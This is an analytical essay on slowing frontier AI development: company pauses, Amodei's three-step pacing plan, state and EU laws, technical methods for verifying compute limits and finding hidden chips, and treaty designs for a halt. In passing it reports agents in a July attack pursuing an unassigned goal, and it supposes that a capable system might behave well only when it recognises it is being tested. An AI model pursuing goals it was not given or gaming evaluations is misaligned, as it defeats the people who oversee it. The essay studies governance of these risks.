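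Investors may also begin to put pressure on AI companies. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June, according to The Decoder. The draft was confidential, and the company said a listing would depend on market conditions and other factors, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. In September Anthropic was still preparing to list, so public shareholders had no say in that summer's decisions. A company about to sell shares has a reason to avoid a long pause, because a delay could reduce the share price. But a listing would also make it riskier for a company to claim falsely that it had paused, since investors can sue over misleading statements. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit, which gives them some legal protection if they choose caution.

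### Pacing the whole field

A company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors. In its August post, Anthropic therefore distinguished one company's decisions to put safety before speed from arrangements that slow the whole field. It wanted, as soon as possible, a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing the field. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had just signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for greater coordination. Such a letter shows what the signatories want, which can help build the common knowledge that rivals need, but it does not bind their employers.

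Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind about the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a group of agents in the July attack had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

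The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also endorsed Amodei's essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would do little about superintelligence, because a company could keep building more capable models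 and using them internally.

The evaluators would come from groups such as METR and would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that they can check compliance "at the level of nuts and bolts". This arrangement would be a large improvement on a blog post written weeks after the event, and it is close to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend.

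However, the plan does not give evaluators the power to stop a training run. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an agency that can issue orders. METR would have to persuade the company, tell the public or resign. The company also decides whether to invite evaluators and, without a law, could ask them to leave. Their reports can deter a breach only if they reach someone who will respond, such as a regulator or a rival company. If evaluators could reveal problems only to the company hosting them, they would help it make better-informed decisions but would give competitors no new reason to trust it.

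Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to improve AI more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. In the meantime, companies could adopt common safety standards, which he expects to work better once evaluators can verify that companies meet them.

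Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November. It proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is again a conditional promise, and the company would judge whether the condition had been met. The essay also differs in tone from a post the company published in June, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes as a call for a global pause.

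In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that careful engineering solves most of the safety problems of present systems, but doubts it will be enough for later ones. Amodei hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread because customers and talented recruits reward them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic must also race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which pushes others to race too, and that even the highest safety standards are still far too low. His objection is hard to answer with the present evidence. The practices have spread, as the copied policies and Altman's promise show, but Anthropic's retreat in February shows that competition can also drive standards down.

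### Incumbents and China

Another objection is that pacing protects the companies already in front. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests. The cost of complying could itself protect leading companies, because they can pay for evaluators and extra monitoring more easily than start-ups can. Supporters of pacing can reply that the duties would fall only on frontier developers.

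The design of the speed limit matters more. Suppose the leader uses four times as much training compute as a follower. If the rules let each of them double its compute once a year, the leader keeps its fourfold advantage. If the limit applies only to the leader, and the follower keeps doubling every six months, the follower catches up in two years. Limiting only the leader therefore answers the objection about incumbents, but it makes the leader less willing to agree and eventually puts more developers at the frontier.

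It also increases the worry about China, whose developers are among the followers that American law cannot slow. Amodei proposes combining pacing with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. These measures could widen the American lead, and pacing would then give up part of that lead to allow more time for safety work.

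This reply works only while the lead lasts. If American developers were six months ahead, they could slow down by six months before a Chinese developer caught up. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which would require a longer lead or Chinese cooperation. Even a short delay might help, since the last months before a dangerous capability appears may be the most useful for safety research, but it would not be enough for a problem that takes a decade to solve.

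### What officials can order

The legal rules in force or close to it mostly require companies to publish what they do. In its February announcement, Anthropic credits voluntary policies like its own with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Status | Main duties | Could an official order development to stop? |
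|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | No, but the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No, but the attorney general can seek fines |
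| EU AI Act | Law, with Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Not directly, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

The accord has the widest backing but the weakest legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and said he would appoint someone to oversee it (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An outside auditor could make a breach visible, which would meet the first test of credibility, but a company that ignored the auditor would face no legal penalty. Public embarrassment might make a company repair a security flaw, but it is much less likely to make one abandon a model its future depends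 on.

California's law makes some company promises legally binding. A developer whose model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must follow the framework it publishes. If that framework contained a promise to pause, breaking it could lead to a fine. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could lawfully do what Anthropic did in February. Anthropic also meets the law's requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law may not cover promises it makes elsewhere. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue, which is too little to deter a company from finishing a superintelligence.

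New York's law is similar. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois has added an audit law. Audits check what a company says about itself, which publication alone cannot do, but an auditor's finding stops a training run only if an official with the power to stop it acts on the finding.

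The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand information, evaluate a model, ask the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which could change its plans. Losing European customers would also cost it revenue. But the power to withdraw a model covers only its sale and use in Europe. A developer could leave that market and continue training in the United States, and a company with a decisive technological lead might think the loss worthwhile.

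Some American politicians want to go further, with proposals that include the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office has publicised. Anthropic argues that government should have the authority to intervene when a company deploys a system that presents significant risks. That authority would have let an official block the release of GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI had gone ahead with it. But if the authority applied only from release, it would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research, even though that model could already be helping to build its successor.

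## How compliance could be checked

A verifier, who checks an agreement on its members' behalf, would have to establish that declared chips do only permitted work, that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips, and that nobody is doing forbidden research. A cheat needs only one way around the checks and will choose the easiest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance on the least-watched route. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheats at declared data centres but only 30% at hidden ones, the overall chance of catching a violation would be about 30%.

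### Declared chips

Each country would report where its AI chips are and who owns them, and update this list when a chip moves or changes hands. Inspectors would then visit the sites, pick chips at random and compare their identifiers with the list. If a site had secretly removed 1% of its chips, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing the removal, however many chips the site holds. Between visits, cameras and monitored doors would make it hard to take chips out.

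The registry, the counts and the jointly monitored doors need political permission more than new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI (November 2024), estimates that governments could set up the registry and the counts in less than a year and the monitored doors in less than two years.

Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site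 inspection as established but invasive. Scher and Thiergart expected the location method to take two to four years. Its main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

Besides locating the chips, the verifier has to tell whether they are being used for training or for inference, the ordinary use of a trained model. One way is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would hinder training across groups, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. Inference could continue, since a model that answers in text sends out very little data.

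If connections between groups of chips were limited to one megabyte a second, each could carry about 250,000 word fragments a second. But an update for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send. A training run with 20,000 exchanges would last over a century. Scher and Thiergart consider this limit one of the most promising near-term methods because it uses existing technology and inspectors never see the operator's code. However, it could also block images and video, and training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken it. A group of 128 H100 chips could also reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months, so under that treaty the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would need other checks too.

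Another way to check compliance is to measure the electricity that a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two versions. In the first, a verifier uses examples to teach software to recognise training. Two earlier studies from 2026 that did this identified workloads with 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% when an operator disguised the training in a way the software had not seen. In the second, the verifier records the permitted work and flags anything that looks different, so nobody has to predict the disguises.

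Kimpson tested the alternative by clamping a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of activity. Software trained only on recordings of the chip answering prompts or idling flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

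The method depends on the original recording being accurate. If the inspectors leave out some permitted work, the alarm may sound almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so they will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software may treat training as normal and never raise the alarm. Inspectors can test the software by running a known training job, but Kimpson found a case in which the software passed this test and still missed disguised training.

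The experiment used one chip, a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run uses many chips, so inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at once, but a one-chip experiment cannot show how well that would work.

Inspectors can also check what the operator says it ran. The operator logs its code, data and intermediate results, and the inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of the work on computers that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. But repeating an AI computation does not always give identical numbers, so the inspectors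 have to accept near matches. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might exploit this by inventing plausible results for work it never did.

Accurate records can also omit work, so the verifier has to add up the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken and compare them with the chip-hours available. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is enough for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the draft treaty's limit. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that methods that observe chips from outside are imprecise, and think these methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation.

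Records kept by the chips themselves could be more precise. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, and that software could log each job and sign the log. Some chips already have such features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they would withstand a government determined to break them. They cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in comparable Intel and AMD technologies. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

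A cheaper option is to seal each existing AI chip in a box with a simpler processor that both sides have examined. The processor would monitor the chip, and any attempt to open the box would destroy it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. They suggest that building the same security into the chips themselves would take three to five years.

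If none of these methods satisfies inspectors, they can have the operator cut the power and then watch that the chips stay off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore consider the problem of declared chips technically solvable and worry more about undeclared chips.

### Undeclared chips

New chips would be easier to track than those already sold because the supply chain is narrow. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused. A factory for advanced chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today, so a hidden stock would have to come mostly from chips already sold.

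Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research institute Epoch AI to estimate how large that stock could be. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million untraced. Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of them.

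Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. A building with 1,000 H100s needs only chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In the analysis that produced these figures, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

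Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit, but a 100-kilowatt site is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

The table compares what an outsider could see with what the hidden chips could do. The times assume the chips run at 40% of peak speed. The last two columns use the draft treaty's ceiling and the higher ceiling in other proposals, including Aguirre's.

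| Hidden H100s | Power | Outside signs, without concealment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusual for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hotel's | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10 months | About 800 years |

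Satellites could therefore help enforce the higher ceiling but not the lower one, which 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed within a month. Better algorithms would let such small sites do more with the same computation. Deliberate concealment also makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. However, they acknowledge that the 10-megawatt detection limit comes from one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

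Intelligence agencies could find sites that satellites miss by recruiting sources, intercepting messages and tracking payments for chips or staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also proposes international search warrants, approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so the convention offers little evidence of how a government would react to a surprise inspection of a military data centre.

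Whistleblowers need money and protection. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays them 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Secrets are harder to keep in a large team. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and having AI systems do more of the work would reduce the number of people who knew.

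### Forbidden research

Research is harder to find than a data centre, because a new training method may be only an idea and a few pages of code. Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with a ban on such research, but doesn't say exactly which research they should ban.

Many of the measures apply to known AI companies. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI tools could read a company's code and report only apparent violations, so human inspectors would not see the rest. Researchers could submit their plans in advance, and several employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no banned work was under way. Scher considers the signed statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheater.

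AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors could examine digital records, question employees and enter buildings, an unapproved training run would be as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of an air-traffic controller. This is plausible for a company that inspectors already know about, but a secret project would be run at a site they are not monitoring.

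Inspectors can make secret research less useful. A hidden team might invent a better training method on a few chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to use it, and most large clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods. This would not stop a team with a large secret cluster.

The paper concedes, citing one study, that researchers developed about half the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers would still need larger clusters to test ideas that require a large run.

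Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do AI research. Until then, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and inspectors can look for either. After that, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Companies could screen requests to their models, but users might disguise them. Governments could let chips run only approved models, but no test can yet prove that a model cannot do AI research.

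A ban might work reasonably well even if inspectors missed some violations, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its level before the ban, and calls the figure speculative. If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year and the rate of progress is proportional to effort, the same gain would take ten years at 10% of present effort and a century at 1%. But progress may slow by less than this, since the people who continue might be the most capable or have AI systems working for them.

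The same measures could help a government spy on its critics or suppress legitimate science. Scher warns that some of them would need extremely careful safeguards, and considers whistleblower programmes among the least intrusive.

### Inspection without exposing secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show the rival how to attack. If mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state and an open race is worth 4, the state gains 6 from an agreement and will refuse inspections that expose secrets worth more than 6. If less thorough inspections would miss too much to satisfy its rival, the two cannot reach an agreement even though both want one.

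In one respect, this problem is worse for AI than for missiles, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. The code may also reveal how to train a better one. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, although Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to check a data centre's work without handing over its data:

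1. A device on every cable into or out of the data centre computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the work and reports whether it matches the declaration and follows the rules.

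The device would also remove ways for an operator to hide messages, such as tiny variations in timing. Optical splitters would let each side watch the signals that matter to it, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other controlled. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret computation out of the data centre, but would not prevent the computation itself. Inspectors would still have to check that the building had no other cable or hidden transmitter.

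A verifier that receives only yes-or-no answers could not steal a model from them, because the answers to 3,200 checks contain at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, while a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. The verifier might still learn something valuable, such as whether a rival uses a particular training method, so the two sides would need to agree on the questions in advance.

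The secure facility also has to satisfy both sides. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and guard the computers, while the operator controls the room around them and checks everything that leaves. Another option is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without revealing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, but existing versions may be too easy for a state to break. AI auditors could investigate more flexibly than a fixed program, and operators could wipe the auditors' memories afterwards. But both sides would have to trust the auditor as well as the computer it ran on.

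These methods are most useful at declared sites for reducing the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. They help much less with surprise inspections, because a government may not want foreigners inside a secret military building even if it contains no AI chips.

### Combining methods that are ready with methods that are not

The times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates, except the one for network devices. Each is the time needed to do the work, so it stays the same until someone starts the work.

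| Method | State of development | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical counts | Usable with existing technology | Under 1 year |
| Satellite search for large sites | In use | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | In use in other fields | Little preparation |
| Location by response time | Proposed, some components exist | 2–4 years |
| Monitoring of supply current | Laboratory demonstration on one chip | No estimate |
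| Repeating samples of logged work | Research protocols, no shared secure facility | No estimate |
| Network devices that record hashes | Design only | A few months for a demonstration |
| Sealed box with a monitoring processor | Proposed | 2–3 years, including fitting |
| Strong security inside AI chips | Partial and probably breakable | 3–5 years |

Baker and colleagues organise methods for checking compliance into six layers, each of which could in principle work on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, and reported in 2025 that most of the necessary research was receiving little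 or no attention.

Several weak layers can together make a fairly strong check. If three layers each have a 40% chance of catching a violation, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The chance that at least one catches it is therefore about 78%, well above the 25% that was enough to deter cheating in the simple prisoner's dilemma.

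The figure is lower if the same precautions defeat several layers. Suppose that a quarter of secret projects are so well guarded that all three layers miss them, and that each layer independently catches 53% of the rest. Each layer still catches 40% overall, but together they catch only about 67%. If half of the projects are that well guarded and each layer independently catches 80% of the rest, together they catch about 50%. If all three layers always succeed or fail together, they catch 40%, the same as one layer.

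Adding layers also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each layer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest state, the chance that at least one will is about 14%. Acting only when two layers agree would cut false alarms to less than 1%, but it would also reduce detection from 78% to 35%. The verifier would do better to respond to a single alarm by asking for an explanation or a closer inspection before making an accusation.

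Checks that rely on people are the ones governments could use soonest, but they are also likely to fail together. A small, loyal team at an isolated site could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work with the same precautions. Sensors and chip logs would fail for different reasons, but inspectors can install them only at sites they know about. For hidden sites, the most independent check available now is records of chip sales, which still don't account for about a million chips.

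## Who would decide, who could leave and when a halt would end

An inspector who finds an undeclared cluster of chips has to report it to a body with the authority to call it a violation. That body would also have to adjust the limits as algorithms improve and, one day, decide that people can build a superintelligence safely. Researchers have proposed several such bodies, which differ in how many governments would have a vote and in whether advanced AI development would stop everywhere, continue in one place or not stop at all.

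### Five designs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give most of the power to the United States and China. They would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. The council would set policy and the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body. That body's staff would track chips, check how people use them and define the forbidden research. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues want few states in charge so that the rules can change quickly.

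Another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. It copies the structure of the chemical weapons inspectorate and the voting rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All member states would meet at least once a year, with one vote each. Between meetings, a council of 15 would run the agency, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected to two-year terms. No member would have a veto, and a majority could order an inspection, so the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent members.

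The IAEA is a good model for inspections but a weaker one for setting limits. Its inspectors look for materials, such as plutonium, whose dangerous properties do not change. An AI agency would have to keep redefining what is dangerous, because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by about a factor of three every year.

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty built around a global compute cap, a ban on training any system with more than an agreed amount of computation. Its members would negotiate an enforcement agency afterwards. This would let states agree on the main rule early, but would postpone the argument about who runs the agency.

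In the same year, Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would forbid such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Development could then continue without a race between developers. But a mistake in the laboratory could still be fatal, and whoever controlled it would control the most powerful technology in the world. They chose not to address whether states would agree to the proposal.

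Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies continue developing AI, without a halt, under rules set by their host government, and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. Bostrom argues that this is more practical than an international project if time is short, because companies, shareholders and corporate law already exist. Wide ownership would spread the profits but not necessarily control, since a country that owned 1% of a company would receive 1% of its dividends, but other shareholders could outvote it on every question of safety.

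| Design | Who decides | What happens to advanced AI work | How development could go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China, by consensus | It stops everywhere | Both agree to relax the limits |
| The book's agency | A council of 15, mostly by majority | It stops everywhere | A council majority raises the limits, or all members accept an amendment |
| Global compute cap | The member states | It stops above the cap | Members raise the cap |
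| MAGIC | The member states together | It continues in one laboratory | The laboratory decides to go on |
| Open global investment | Companies and shareholders, under the host government's rules | It continues in companies | No special decision |

### What two governments could do to the rest

Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a medium-sized model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, it would have to submit all its training code and data for review. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and give written approval before the run could start. The inspectors could not take data away, but the technical body would have to give Washington and Beijing everything it learned about this run or about anyone else. Brazil would have no such right to information about American or Chinese runs.

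Brazil could not change these rules either. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Any amendment would take effect once the council's own members agreed, so two governments could rewrite a treaty that bound nearly every state. A country that disliked this could stay out, but then it could not own or operate large clusters of AI chips.

The two council members would also be hard to hold to account. A surprise inspection requires the council's consensus, so as written the United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's intelligence agencies to watch the other. Refusing an inspection would itself look suspicious, but suspicion is weaker evidence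 than a report from inspectors inside the building. A finding that a council member had broken the treaty would also need that member's vote.

| Question | MIRI's draft | The book's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a surprise inspection? | Every council member | A majority of the council |
| Who can change the training limits? | The technical body, subject to each council member's veto | The agency's staff, with a majority of the council |
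| Who can amend the treaty? | The council, by consensus | All members, and any one can block a change |
| Who pays? | Council members | All members, on a scale based on UN dues |
| Can a member leave? | Yes, with 12 months' notice and without its AI chips | The same |

The agency version is fairer to small countries, which makes it harder for large ones to accept. The American and Chinese governments would have to open their data centres to inspectors sent by a committee that might outvote them. Scher and colleagues expect states with large economies and armies to join only if the agreement suits their interests, and leave the council's final membership to negotiation.

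Neither version gives a seat to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Both suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China accepted that arrangement for reactors but may be less willing to accept it for the factories that supply the AI industry.

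### Leaving

Both MIRI versions let a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a formula from older arms treaties. The member must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or let inspectors make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond what they could find in earlier treaties.

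The clause is strict because an ordinary right to leave would defeat the treaty. A government could obey every rule while it gathered chips, then leave and use them. But a government determined to build superintelligence may refuse to surrender its chips, and the one-year notice period gives other governments little time to respond. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish even a 10^27 FLOP training run before that period ended. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find this breakout time (the time a violator needs to complete a forbidden project) too short. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more, but people would also lose the uses of AI that the draft is meant to preserve.

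They mention several ways to make leaving harder, none of which the draft requires. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could need regular licences from several countries, which would stop renewing them if the owner withdrew. Members could also move their most important data centres to third countries, which could seize them. Each of these would work better than a promise to hand over equipment later, but would give foreign governments power over an economy that depends on AI, even while everyone complied.

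North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and UN sanctions did not make it give up its nuclear weapons, which shows how little a legal procedure can do. North Korea was a small, poor country, whereas if the United States or China left the halt, the remaining members would be trying to confiscate the chips of a nuclear superpower.

### Who would say that it is safe

None of the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft specifies how the halt would end. The agreement has unlimited duration, and the conditions for lifting the halt appear only in the discussion before the articles. Besides progress on alignment and controls on misuse, Scher and colleagues suggest the world might first need a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. The halt might therefore end in something like MAGIC. They add that leaders may also want solutions to unemployment, the concentration of power and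 geopolitical instability. Each extra condition makes sense by itself, but the halt might never end if a council had to solve unemployment first.

The book's version is even more open-ended. It includes no plan for resuming development, because agreeing on one looks harder than agreeing to stop, and states could negotiate the two separately. Leaving out the plan may be the only way to get states to sign, but they would then be agreeing to a halt without knowing what the others would require to end it.

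The technical body is the natural candidate to certify safety, because it could test the models that members train legally and would have staff who understood them. But those models would be small, and a method that keeps a 10^24 FLOP model obedient might fail on a system that can outwit its testers. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear at capability levels where people could not recover from a failure.

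The draft does allow researchers to gather better evidence, because the technical body may exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, subject to the council's veto. Researchers could train a somewhat larger model under guard, predict how it would behave, test it, and train a larger one only if their predictions were right. This is roughly how engineers test a new aircraft. But nobody knows at which step a mistake would become irreversible, and a capable system might behave well during the tests because it recognised them.

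A long record of success would also not be enough to certify an alignment method. A method that seriously failed on 26% of systems would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on ten in a row by luck. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 300 successes in a row. Even then, the calculation assumes that the tested systems resemble the superintelligence, which is the point in doubt. Besides a record, certifiers would need an explanation of why the method works and a way to look inside a system to confirm it.

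"Established consensus", another of the suggested conditions, needs a definition of who must agree. If it required that no more than 5% of AI researchers see a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the field would be far from meeting it, since 38% did in the 2023 survey. Governments could also influence the answer by choosing the experts. Career interests could bias those experts towards finding the evidence inadequate if their jobs depend on the halt, or convincing if they hope to work at the laboratory that opens afterwards.

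### Ending too early or never

In MIRI's draft, neither the United States nor China could lift the halt alone. This rule is the draft's main protection against a leading state declaring success early. But the two could lift the halt together without anyone else's consent. They might do so because the science was ready, or because both expected to gain from building superintelligence before third countries caught up. A government could also get around the limits by calling a large training run a safety evaluation, unless its rival vetoed the exemption.

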